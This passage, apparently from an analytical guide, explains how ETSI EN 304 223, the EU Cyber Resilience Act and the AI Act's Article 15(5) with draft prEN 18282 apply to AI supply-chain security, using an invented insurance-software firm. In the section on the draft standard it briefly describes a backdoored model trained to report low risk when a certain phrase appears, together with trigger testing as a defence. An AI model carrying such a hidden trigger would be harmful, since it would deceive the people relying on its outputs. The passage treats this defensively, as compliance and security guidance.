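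The tests might work like those for an earlier ETSI standard on internet-connected consumer devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes that standard's companion specification, TS 103 701, which sets out how manufacturers and others can assess products against the baseline requirements. The manufacturer declares which provisions its product meets and explains how. The tester then examines the explanation and tries out the product. Germany's BSI values the specification because it makes test results comparable.

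Some AI provisions would be simple to test. An assessor could read the firm's disclosure policy, send a test report to the address it gives and see whether anyone replies. For the hash provision, the assessor could check a downloaded model file against its published hash.

Other provisions need criteria that the standard doesn't supply. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether an inventory is "comprehensive" or a component is "well-documented", although Hall describes the requirements as "clear, testable". The firm's model would fail almost any test of good documentation, but many models are harder to judge because they have a model card that leaves out the training data. TS 104 216 would have to state how much documentation is enough. Until it does, a company's claim to follow the standard depends largely on its own interpretation.

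### Deadlines, databases and component lists

The standard requires a Developer to tell System Operators about unresolved threats and security updates, but it sets no deadline for doing so. PyTorch's 79-day gap between fix and advisory would therefore not clearly have broken the standard, had it applied. The guide recommends that a disclosure policy include timelines for acknowledging and resolving reports, and one of its examples includes a commitment to reply within 48 hours. A provider that wants firm deadlines from its suppliers has to put them in its contracts.

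The standard also does not name a vulnerability database or define "vulnerability". This avoids tying a long-lived text to one service, which is a reasonable precaution given that the US National Vulnerability Database cut back its analysis in April 2026. But a firm could ignore every disputed record, miss the Ray flaw and still claim to follow secure supply chain processes. ETSI could have avoided both problems by requiring organisations to record which databases they check, how often they check them, and which entries they filter out.

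No provision in the standard mentions software bills of materials (SBOMs). They appear only in the list of references, as a link to CISA's page on the subject. The April specification classed this link as a normative reference, meaning a document that users need to apply the text, while the European Standard classes it as informative. ETSI reclassified all 21 normative references in the same way, including company documents from Google and Cisco and an outdated draft from NIST, so the change does not by itself indicate a deliberate retreat from SBOMs.

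The duty to keep an inventory partly makes up for this. An SBOM would meet much of it, but so might a manually updated spreadsheet, which would probably list vLLM but omit Starlette, a dependency installed with it. The word "interdependencies" suggests that Starlette belongs on the list, but the standard doesn't specify how many levels of dependencies to include. CISA's guidance on SBOMs is much clearer on this point.

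### The case for a general baseline

Supporters of the standard see its generality as an advantage. Hall argues that organisations can refer to one baseline in their internal policies, supplier requirements and purchasing, and that the baseline makes audit evidence easier to produce. For the small firm, this could mean answering one set of questions instead of a different questionnaire from each insurer. The division into roles also helps, because it prompts the firm and the insurers to settle who will install patches and who will inform users.

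Research on AI supply chains supports the need for a standard like EN 304 223. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) at the University of Oxford found that organisations increasingly rely on libraries, cloud services and models outside their control, and then have trouble tracing where components came from and who is accountable for them. The centre recommends a shared language and practical guidance. Its research does not show that ETSI's standard in particular improves security.

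ETSI's *A world first* (2026) also promises lower compliance costs, but gives no figures. It cites feedback from national standards bodies in over 30 European countries and ETSI's comparisons of its requirements with American and Singaporean guidance. A company that sells in several markets could use these comparisons to avoid duplicate work.

Infosecurity Magazine's comparison supports the objection that the standard adds little to the content of the British code. But national bodies across Europe have to adopt a European Standard, and a German or Spanish buyer is more likely to accept one than a British government code.

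A more serious doubt is whether AI needs a security baseline of its own. The standard's introduction stresses how AI differs from traditional software, but Cadzow (2025), who chairs the ETSI committee responsible, acknowledged in the talk *AI Security Standards* that the established principles of confidentiality, integrity and availability "still apply". The flaws in Starlette, PyTorch and Ray were all conventional, and the attackers who compromised LiteLLM used stolen credentials. A firm that read the due diligence provision literally could spend its effort on data poisoning and overlook the web framework beneath its model. The standard therefore works best as an addition to ordinary software security processes, which several of its provisions assume an organisation already has.

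Some defend the vague wording because the same text has to suit a hospital's chatbot, a company that trains large models and a small team that publishes one for free. A 48-hour patching deadline might be too slow for the hospital and impossible for the small team. ETSI accepts that some duties of Developers are "less applicable" to open-source models, but doesn't list them, so volunteers can't tell which ones they may ignore. A stricter standard could have set different deadlines for different kinds of organisation. As it stands, the buyer has to turn the general duties into specific ones.

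### Legal standing and adoption

No law requires companies to follow EN 304 223, but a contract can make it binding. If an insurer's contract requires a firm to meet the standard, a missing inventory breaches that contract.

The standard also gives no presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act. A standard gives that presumption only if the European Commission has requested it and then cited it in the EU's Official Journal. In May 2025 Cadzow told a workshop that the Commission had not invited ETSI to work on its request for AI Act standards. Two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing those standards, and their draft on cybersecurity is prEN 18282. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's standard lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports.

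ETSI's public statements can make the standard's link to the EU AI Act seem stronger than it is. *A world first* connects the standard's new status with "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act", and describes it as "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity rules. Cadzow reported that the April specification covers most of the requirements in ETSI's own comparison with the Act. Providers can use that comparison when preparing evidence, but they still have to show separately that their systems meet the law.

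At least two countries have adopted the standard as planned. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published ETSI's text the following week. National bodies were obliged to adopt it, so their doing so is not evidence of demand from companies. In January 2026 techUK reported that the British government was looking for ways to encourage wider use and would update its own code to match the standard.

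There is much less evidence that companies use the standard. *A world first* describes the guide's invented scenarios, in which a law firm, a hospital and a fraud detection company might apply the requirements. The article appeared five months after the standard was adopted and names no company that has put it into practice.

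## The Cyber Resilience Act: checking components and reporting exploited flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected hardware, is binding, whereas a company has to follow EN 304 223 only if a contract requires it. The Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), places most of its duties on a product's *manufacturer*, which for an AI product is the provider.

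Only part of the Act applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. The duties to check components, list them and deliver products with secure settings start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* implementation page. The Commission has explained how it interprets the Act in frequently asked questions from December 2025 and guidance of 27 July 2026. Neither document is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. National authorities will probably follow them anyway.

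### Which AI products the Act covers

The Act covers a product if a company supplies it commercially on the EU market and its intended or foreseeable use involves a connection to a device or network. A free product, such as an app, can qualify. For software, the main test is where it runs. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, a law firm's summary of the July guidance, the Act applies to software that users obtain and run on their own systems. Software that runs elsewhere and that users only access is generally not covered.

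Whether the Act covers the insurers' assistant from the earlier examples depends on how the small firm supplies it. If the firm sells it as a package that each insurer installs on its own servers, the Act covers the whole package, including the model and vLLM. If the firm runs the assistant itself and the insurers' claims staff open it only in a browser, the Act does not apply.

Many AI products combine the two arrangements. If the firm sells a desktop program that sends each policy document to the firm's server, where the model reads it, the Act treats the software on that server as part of the product, under the name *remote data processing*. Software qualifies if the processing happens at a distance, the program would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or is responsible for its development. If the program instead calls a model that OpenAI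 or Anthropic runs as an independent service, the last condition isn't met, and the model stays outside the Act even though the product can't answer a question without it.

This distinction depends on how a product reaches its users, not on how dangerous a flaw in it would be. An attacker who takes over vLLM gains much the same control whoever owns the server. There is still a reason to treat installed software more strictly: its buyers depend on the maker to send them an update, while the maker of a hosted service can patch it for everyone at once. Another EU law, Directive 2022/2555, also sets security rules for cloud services, but it generally excludes small companies.

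The Act is less clear about model weights sold on their own. It defines software as computer code, and a safetensors file contains only numbers. The Act plainly covers a product that combines the file with a program to run it, but a company that sells the file alone could argue that it has not sold software. The argument would be weaker for a pickle file, which contains instructions.

The Cyber Resilience Act exempts some products, including vehicles and parts made only for them, because they have their own rules. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act connects the two laws' security requirements.

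### No known exploitable vulnerabilities at sale

From December 2027, a manufacturer may not place a product on the market with a known exploitable vulnerability. This essential requirement, in Part I of Annex I to the Act, does not oblige manufacturers to make products without any flaws.

A vulnerability is *exploitable* if an attacker could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) suggest checking whether the product runs the vulnerable code, what access an attacker would need, and whether other safeguards block the attack. In the worked check of the small firm's components, the server's copy of PyTorch had a flaw in loading pickle files, but the server loaded only a safetensors file. The firm could sell a product in that state if it documented its reasoning, but not one with the unpatched vLLM flaw, because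 customers' requests reached the vulnerable code.

The Act does not define when a manufacturer knows of a vulnerability. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March that the July guidance replaced, counts a flaw as known if it appears in a prominent public database, such as the European Vulnerability Database or the CVE List. A manufacturer can also know of a flaw from a researcher's private report, its own tests or prominent coverage in reliable media. It then has a limited time to check whether the report is true and whether the flaw affects its product.

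On this reading, Ray's missing login is a known vulnerability even though Anyscale disputes it, because it has a CVE record. A company that bundles Ray with its product must work out whether attackers could reach the flaw there, and cannot rely on the "disputed" label to decide.

The requirement applies only when a product is placed on the market. Under the draft, this happens for downloadable software when a version is first offered, regardless of when a customer buys a copy. In the draft's example, a company releases version 1.0.0 on 1 January 2028 and sells a copy on 15 January. If a flaw in one of its libraries became public on 10 January, the later sale would not breach this requirement, but the company would have to deal with the flaw without delay under its continuing duty to handle vulnerabilities.

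### Due diligence on components

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, so that the components do not compromise the product's security. This duty expressly covers free and open-source components that nobody supplies commercially. The amount of checking depends on the risk, and section 4.4 of the European Commission's FAQ lists ten possible checks. The right-hand column shows how each check applies to the insurers' assistant.

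| Check | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Does the component have a CE marking, the manufacturer's sign that it meets EU requirements? | Possible for a commercial library, but not for a volunteer project outside the Act |
| Does it receive regular security updates? | Read vLLM's release history |
| Which vulnerabilities do public databases list? | Search for the exact version of every component |
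| Does it pass additional security tests? | Send malformed requests to the serving software |
| What does software composition analysis, an automatic search for components inside components, find? | Starlette inside vLLM |
| Can the manufacturer isolate a highly critical component? | Run the model server without access to the claims database's password |
| Is there an SBOM for the component? | Compare it with the firm's own list |
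| How long will its maker support it? | Find out who will fix this version in four years |
| Does its intended purpose fit the product? | Ray's documentation assumes a network closed to outsiders |
| How good is the supplier's own security? | Ask who can publish a release and how the project protects its credentials |

No single check is compulsory. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, call for "one or more" of the first four, and the FAQ adds the others as examples. The FAQ's database check is also less strict: the manufacturer looks up a component's registered vulnerabilities and builds its product so that they do no harm, rather than verifying that the component has none, as in the recital. This is more realistic for a library as large as PyTorch, but it leaves more to the manufacturer's judgement.

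The Act is stricter than EN 304 223, which asks for due diligence in line with a firm's existing development processes. Under the Act, components must not compromise the product, so a firm can't excuse a failure by showing that it followed its own careless process.

A manufacturer can use components without a CE marking and doesn't have to make them comply with the Act. If a component has the marking, the manufacturer can rely on the supplier's declaration as part of its own evidence. This will help little at first, because many components in use in December 2027 will date from before the requirements applied. For open-source components, the Commission may set up voluntary attestation programmes, which would spare thousands of manufacturers from repeating the same examination.

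### Telling the maintainer

Unlike EN 304 223, the Act requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component (Article 13(6)).

The July guidance, as Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, describes three situations in which no report is necessary:

- The manufacturer can confirm that the maintainer already knows of the vulnerability.
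- The component no longer has a maintainer.
- The manufacturer develops its own separate copy and has stopped depending on the original project for updates.

If a project has a security policy or a private channel for reports, manufacturers should follow the policy or use the channel, especially if early publication would put users at risk. They should not try to comply by posting publicly on GitHub about an unpatched flaw.

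The exception for flaws that the maintainer already knows about should protect volunteers from some duplicate reports. Thousands of products contain Starlette, and without the exception each manufacturer might have to send Starlette's maintainer the same message. The exception works best once an advisory is public, because before that a manufacturer usually can't tell what the maintainer knows. Two researchers reported the Starlette flaw independently in early 2026 for the same reason.

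The March draft further limits the reporting duty to flaws that are in the component itself and in the version the manufacturer uses. For example, when vLLM loaded model files without PyTorch's restricted mode, the mistake was in vLLM, so a manufacturer that noticed it would have had to tell vLLM's maintainers, not PyTorch's.

A manufacturer that writes its own fix for a component must also share the fix with the component's maintainer. According to the European Commission's draft, it should send the code under a compatible licence and in a form that the maintainer can easily check and merge. The maintainer may reject the fix or solve the problem another way, and the manufacturer does not have to adopt the maintainer's solution.

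### Component lists, disclosure policies and default settings

Part II of Annex I sets out how manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities during a product's support period. This period is at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time.

The manufacturer has to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, but the list only has to cover the product's top-level dependencies. A list for the insurers' assistant could therefore omit Starlette, which CISA's 2026 baseline would include. A manufacturer that lists only the minimum may find its other duties hard to meet, because it must handle vulnerabilities in every component, including those not on the list. The manufacturer doesn't have to publish the SBOM, but market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can ask for it.

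Manufacturers also need a policy for coordinated vulnerability disclosure and an address where outsiders can report flaws. Once a security update is available, they have to publish information about the flaw it fixes. They may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would do more harm than good. A manufacturer that published nothing about a flaw for 79 days after releasing a fix, as PyTorch's developers did in 2025, would therefore need a good reason.

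Part I of the annex requires secure default settings, and Langflow's automatic administrator login would be very hard to defend under that requirement. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the maker of a component is responsible for the settings it delivers, and a company that later changes them in its own product is responsible for the change. If the small firm bundles Ray with the assistant, it must therefore deliver a safe configuration of the whole product, whatever Ray's own defaults are.

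A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different settings only for a product tailored to that customer and under explicit contract terms. The assistant would not count as tailored if every insurer received basically the same software with a different logo and a few extra connections.

The Act also calls for automatic security updates, switched on by default and easy to turn off, where they suit the product. They may not suit software on an insurer's servers, since an unplanned update could interrupt work. The firm still has to tell the insurers about each update and provide it without delay and free of charge. The firm isn't responsible if an insurer then fails to install the update.

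### When the maintainer will not fix a flaw

Maintainers sometimes reject a reported vulnerability, as Anyscale did with Ray's missing login in 2023, or abandon a project. In both cases, a manufacturer that uses the component remains responsible for its own product. The European Commission's FAQ suggests disabling the affected function, replacing the component or writing a patch. A firm that bundled Ray could turn off the dashboard or put its own login in front of it.

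Not every flaw needs an immediate patch. In one of the FAQ's examples, the software in a Wi-Fi router contains a library with a memory flaw, but the router never calls the vulnerable functions. The manufacturer can record the flaw and remove the library in the next regular release. In another, attackers can take control of a smart home hub over the internet, so the manufacturer may have to issue a patch at once. If a very serious flaw can't be repaired or contained, the manufacturer may have to recall the product, though the FAQ expects this to be rare and mainly a problem for hardware.

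The five-year support period could be demanding for AI products, because their components change quickly. In March 2031, a firm might have to repair a flaw in an inference library from 2028 that nobody else still maintains. The Act lets a manufacturer fix only the latest version of its software if users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without paying to change their hardware or software environment. If the new version of the assistant includes a larger model that needs a more expensive graphics processor, the firm would have to keep repairing the old version too.

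Manufacturers should also deliver security fixes separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. Separating them is sometimes not feasible with AI components. The vLLM project, for example, fixed one of its loading flaws by moving to a newer version of PyTorch, which could also change how other parts of a product behave. Under the FAQ, a combined update is acceptable when the fix depends on the functional change.

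### Reporting an exploited flaw: a worked timeline

Article 14, the part of the Act already in force, requires a manufacturer to report an actively exploited vulnerability in its product to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA. The report has three stages, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days.

Suppose the small firm sells the installed version of the assistant, which includes an open-source inference library. The events below are invented.

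| Date and time | Event | Effect under Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February 2027, 09:00 | An insurer finds an unknown program on the server that runs the assistant | The firm investigates |
| 1 February, 16:00 | Server logs show that an intruder used a flaw in the inference library to run the program | The firm is now aware of active exploitation |
| Tuesday 2 February, 16:00 | | Deadline for the early warning, 24 hours after awareness |
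| Thursday 4 February, 16:00 | | Deadline for the full notification, 72 hours after awareness |
| Monday 8 February | The firm sends all customers a setting that blocks the attack | The 14-day period begins |
| Monday 22 February | | Deadline for the final report |
| Monday 1 March | The library's maintainer releases a patch, and the firm includes it in an update | No new deadline |

The period starts when the firm becomes aware of the exploitation, which can be later than the first complaint. Under the Commission's test, the firm is aware once an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. In the example, the insurer's message at 09:00 could have had many explanations, and the firm found the right one from the logs seven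 hours later. The firm should record both times. According to the same guide, the reporting platform did not record the moment of awareness for exploited vulnerabilities when it opened, so a firm accused of reporting late would have to rely on its own records.

In the early warning, which can be short, the firm mainly reports that the flaw has been exploited and lists the EU countries where it has supplied the product. The 72-hour notification adds general information about the flaw and the attack, a first assessment, and any measures the firm or its users can take. The final report describes the flaw, its severity, the fix, and anything the firm knows about the attacker.

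The 14 days start with the first corrective or mitigating measure, even a temporary workaround. In the example, the final report is therefore due a week before the maintainer's patch exists. Without the workaround, the period would have started only with the patch. Article 14 sets no deadline for a fix, and the duty to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay" does not apply until December 2027.

The firm must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and what they can do about it. This duty may matter more to the other insurers than the official report does, because they run the same library.

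A malicious release, as in the LiteLLM compromise, is a *severe incident*, a category that includes incidents capable of introducing malicious code into a product. The first two reporting deadlines are the same as for exploited vulnerabilities, but the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

### Which companies have to report

The same library may be part of hundreds of products, but not all of their makers have to report. Addleshaw Goddard notes that under the July guidance, a manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component only if it is exploitable in the manufacturer's own product and somebody has exploited it there. For the invented attack, this would give the following results:

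| Company or person | Must it report? |
|---|---|
| The small firm, whose customer was attacked | Yes |
| A company that includes the library but has removed the vulnerable function | No |
| A company whose product is exploitable, but which has no reliable evidence of an attack on it | No. It still has to deal with the flaw once the main duties apply |
| A company that uses the library only in a browser-based service | No, since the Act does not cover the service |
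| A company that develops the library and sells it | Yes, once it is aware of the attack, because the library is its own product |
| A volunteer who maintains the library without earning money from it | No |

An entry in a public catalogue therefore doesn't trigger the reporting duty by itself. CISA listed the Starlette flaw as exploited on 2 September 2026, but a manufacturer whose product contains Starlette has to report only if it learns of an attack through that product. SAFECode, a software industry group, advises companies to ask first whether the exploitation occurred in their product or "merely in a third-party component somewhere else".

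This rule prevents hundreds of reports about one attack, but it may hide how far an attack has spread. The maker of installed software often can't see its customers' servers, and it may never become aware of an attack if it receives no logs and few complaints. The authorities would then hear only from manufacturers that monitor their products well.

The duty to report attacks also covers old products, such as one first sold in 2020, even if the support period has ended. A manufacturer does not have to report an attack that it knew about before 11 September 2026, but it must report one that it learns of later, even if it knew about the vulnerability before that date.

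### ENISA's reporting platform

Manufacturers report through the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA opened on the day the duty began. A manufacturer makes one report to the CSIRT of the country where it mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions. That CSIRT forwards the report to the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is available. A company with no establishment in the EU finds the right CSIRT by working down a list that starts with the country of its authorised representative and ends with the country where it has the most users.

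According to ENISA's FAQ of 15 October 2026, the platform was still basic after its first month. It accepted only mandatory reports from manufacturers, so a company could not use it to report an unexploited flaw or a near miss. Researchers such as those at X41 D-Sec would have to contact a national CSIRT directly. The platform was available only in English and had no programming interface, so staff had to enter every report by hand.

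The platform also showed the wrong deadline for the second report, counting 48 hours from the early warning instead of 72 hours from when the manufacturer became aware. If the small firm had sent its early warning at 20:00 on 1 February, it would have seen a deadline of 20:00 on 3 February, 20 hours too early. ENISA plans to correct this in a later version. The error makes manufacturers hurry, which is less harmful than showing them a deadline that is too late.

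A representative may submit up to 20 reports for a manufacturer before the CSIRT has verified the representative's link to it, so a small firm doesn't need to register until it has something to report. If the platform is unavailable, the manufacturer must submit the report when service returns, but it can warn the CSIRT directly in the meantime.

ENISA's FAQ gives no figures for the reports received so far. The agency must publish a trend report every two years, and the first is due by September 2028. Until there are figures, it is impossible to tell whether manufacturers are reporting most of the exploitation they discover.

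### Whether early reports create a target

In an open letter of October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, dozens of security specialists argued that the 24-hour deadline would give many government bodies information about flaws that had no fix. They warned that anyone who stole this information could exploit the flaws, and that member states' intelligence services might be tempted to exploit them too. They also feared that early official involvement would disrupt private cooperation between researchers and software makers.

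The Act addresses this partly by requiring manufacturers to report only flaws that a malicious actor has already used, so at least one attacker already knows about them. The early warning also doesn't need to include a technical description of the attack. These limits reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a flaw known to one criminal group is still valuable to others.

The other answer is to delay sharing the report. According to the reporting page of the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the first CSIRT to receive a report can withhold it from its counterparts in exceptional circumstances and on justified cybersecurity grounds. The Commission set out detailed conditions on 11 December 2025 in a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. A manufacturer can use its 72-hour notification to ask for a delay if at least one of three conditions in Article 16(2) applies.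 One is that wider circulation would create an imminent high security risk. ENISA then receives only part of the information until the CSIRT releases the rest.

The small firm could make such a request on 4 February, four days before it has a workaround. But the CSIRT decides whether to delay sharing the report with other countries, and the firm must still send the CSIRT the report. The rule therefore doesn't help a company that distrusts its own national authority. A delay does address the risk of circulating details among many countries, which was the most practical part of the objection.

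ENISA is responsible for the platform's security and must tell the Commission and the network of CSIRTs about any incident that affects it. The agency had national teams and selected manufacturers test the platform before its launch. Such tests can find mistakes, but a central store of reports on unpatched flaws will remain an attractive target for skilled attackers.

The benefit also depends on what the authorities do with a report. An early warning on 2 February could help CSIRTs in other countries notice the same attack on other insurers. If they do not act on it before the patch arrives, the report will have created some risk without protecting anyone.

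### Open-source maintainers and stewards

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to people who contribute code to open-source projects they are not responsible for, or to developers who publish their own open-source software without commercial activity. Under the Act's recitals, regular releases or financial support from manufacturers do not make a project commercial, but charging for the software does. Selling technical support for more than it costs, accepting donations that exceed costs with the intention of making a profit, or using the software to sell other services may also make a project commercial.

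Whether the Act covers a component meant for other companies' products depends on whether its original developer earns money from it. A volunteer who maintains a small web library would normally be outside the Act. A company such as LiteLLM, which publishes its gateway as open source and also runs a hosted service, is harder to classify. The recitals mention a platform "through which the manufacturer monetises other services" as a sign of commercial activity, so the company may well count as a manufacturer.

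The Act creates a category between volunteers and manufacturers, called the *open-source software steward*. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. The recitals mention certain foundations, and the PyTorch Foundation appears to fit the description. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. From 11 December 2027 they must also report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, to the extent that they take part in a product's development. They can't put a CE marking on the software.

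Industry groups had worried that the Commission would define open source too narrowly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* reports that the final guidance accepts common ways of sharing code between original projects and later versions.

This arrangement makes the companies that earn money from a component legally responsible for it. That is fairer than asking a volunteer to guarantee software used by thousands of businesses, but it does not give the volunteer more time. Maintainers may receive better reports and ready-made fixes because of Article 13(6), but they will still have to read them all.

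### Fines and the draft standard on vulnerability handling

Under Article 64, a manufacturer that breaches the essential requirements, the component duties or the reporting duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €250 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €8 million. Authorities must consider a company's size when setting the fine.

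Authorities can't fine microenterprises and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, or open-source stewards for any breach of the Act. The fines in Article 64 take effect only with the main body of the law in December 2027, so the reporting duty applies without them for its first fifteen months.

Manufacturers will eventually be able to use harmonised standards to show that they comply. The most relevant standard for component flaws is prEN 40000-1-3, a draft covering the vulnerability-handling duties in Part II of Annex I. It can give a presumption of compliance only after the EU's Official Journal cites it. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Journal had not cited any standard for the Act as of 27 July 2026.

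The European Commission planned for the first standards in the third quarter of 2026 and more by 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the Act applies in full. Standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer can use another method if its technical documentation explains how that method meets the requirements. A provider that starts work now will have to do so. It can keep the records described for EN 304 223 and add what that standard does not require, mainly an SBOM, evidence of secure default settings and a log of reports to maintainers. Even a finished prEN 40000-1-3 would not show whether the default settings are safe enough, because that requirement is in Part I of the annex.

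## The AI Act and draft standard prEN 18282: what they leave to other rules

Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products based on how they reach users, the EU's AI Act bases its cybersecurity requirement on what an AI system is for. The requirement applies only to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment, education or critical infrastructure, and those with a safety function in products such as lifts and medical devices. Providers must protect these systems against attacks of every kind, but the standard that CEN and CENELEC are drafting to help them covers only attacks specific to AI.

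The insurers' assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because it mainly answers questions about policies. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance for individuals, so the examples below suppose that the small firm also sells insurers a tool that reads applicants' medical reports and suggests a price for life insurance. The firm built this tool by downloading an open-weight language model and training it further.

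### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Finck (2025) explains that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. Robustness mainly concerns errors and faults, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate disruptions.

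Under the cybersecurity requirement in paragraph 5, a high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. This duty also covers vulnerabilities that aren't specific to AI. For example, the pricing tool would have to resist an attacker who used the Starlette flaw to reach its settings and lower the price of a policy.

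The paragraph then turns to AI-specific vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five problems:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a pre-trained component used in training
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model give a wrong answer
- confidentiality attacks, for example to extract training data from the model
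- flaws in the model itself

Model poisoning is the only item on this list that expressly concerns a component made before the provider's own training begins. The provider is responsible for its system even if somebody tampered with the model before the provider downloaded it. This is the hardest part of the requirement for the small firm, because it did not see the original training.

Article 15(5) does not specify how to check a component. It sets no deadline for patches, names no vulnerability database and does not require an SBOM. The Act leaves these details to standards and to the provider's judgement.

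### The written agreement with suppliers

A provider often needs information that only a supplier has. The security company SOCRadar describes a gap between what the Act demands and what companies can enforce, since most use models and products they don't control. Article 25(4) is meant to reduce this gap by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

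The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this article in July 2026. It added AI models to the list by name and made breaches of the article punishable by fines. It kept an exemption for suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks.

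For the pricing tool, the rule would probably work as follows:

| Component | Is a written agreement necessary? |
|---|---|
| Another company's model, used through its cloud service | Yes |
| Training examples labelled by a data company | Probably yes |
| An open-weight general-purpose language model | Yes, despite its open licence |
| A small open-source model that only reads handwriting | Probably not |
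| PyTorch, vLLM and Starlette, downloaded free of charge | No |
| A paid package from Red Hat that contains vLLM | Probably yes, because the Act's recitals deny the exemption to components that a company sells |

The amendment's wording leaves it uncertain whether the small model counts as a "component". The exemption excludes only general-purpose models, which suggests that other models can be components. But the amended list of what suppliers provide mentions models and components separately, so a lawyer could argue that a model is no longer a component.

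Because anyone can download an open-weight general-purpose model, its developer may not know which companies use it in high-risk systems and has no obvious reason to negotiate with each one. The developer could publish standard terms and documentation with the model, but it is unclear whether that would count as a written agreement with the provider. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, warns more generally that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act.

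Article 25(4) does not mention vulnerabilities, so the provider has to raise them with its suppliers. The small firm could ask the data company to record where each example came from, report any tampering within 48 hours and keep old versions for comparison. It could ask the company that runs a hosted model for a security contact and advance notice of model changes. The recital behind the rule, reproduced in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, shows that the duty covers suppliers who help with training, retraining and testing, as well as those whose software ends up in the product.

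The exemption for open-source suppliers is sensible, since a volunteer can't negotiate with every company that uses a free library. But Starlette, PyTorch, Ray and LiteLLM are all open source. A provider that downloaded them without paying would have had no right to a warning under Article 25(4), so it would have had to watch the public databases and release notes itself.

The new fines may also not cover some of the suppliers concerned. They apply to "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers (organisations that use an AI system), authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that sells only labelled data or a software library does not clearly fit any of these roles, so if it refused to sign, the authorities might be able to fine only the provider. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,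 whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so the maximum for a firm with a turnover of €4 million would be €120,000.

### How the draft standard is organised

In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC put prEN 18282 to public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments. The draft is meant to turn Article 15(5) into steps that a provider can follow. The full text costs at least €149.80, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. The free sample, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions, but not the detailed requirements. The account below therefore relies on the table of contents for the draft's structure and on the introduction and scope for its limits.

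The main clauses follow a sequence from circumstances to documentation. In this table, the steps come from the draft, while the examples are invented.

| Step | Example for the pricing tool |
|---|---|
| Determine the relevant circumstances | Applicants supply the medical reports, and the tool's answer affects what they pay |
| Identify AI-specific vulnerabilities | The firm can't inspect how the model's publisher trained it |
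| Identify threats | Somebody trains the model to report a low risk whenever a document contains a certain phrase |
| Determine the risks | An attack is unlikely, but could cost an insurer millions of euros |
| Select and implement measures | Check the model's source, compare its answers with another model's and limit automatic decisions |
| Verify and test | Look for hidden triggers before release and after each change of model |
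| Document | Record the reasoning, the test results and the instructions for insurers |

Separating vulnerabilities from threats is useful because the provider can deal with them in different ways. It can't stop criminals from publishing poisoned models, but it can choose a model with better training records.

The draft's results feed into the provider's general risk management, which has its own draft standard, prEN 18228, rather than into a separate system. The draft does not guarantee complete protection. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is necessary because defences against poisoning are still developing, but it also lets two providers with similar systems choose very different levels of protection.

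The draft offers "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, according to its scope. These may be brief, because the table of contents shows that the section on acceptance criteria starts and ends on the same page. The section on threats to generative AI, the kind of model in the pricing tool, takes up about a page and lacks the detailed subdivisions of the other threats. Both sections may refer to material elsewhere in the draft, which defines prompt injection, for example.

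### Model poisoning in a pre-trained component

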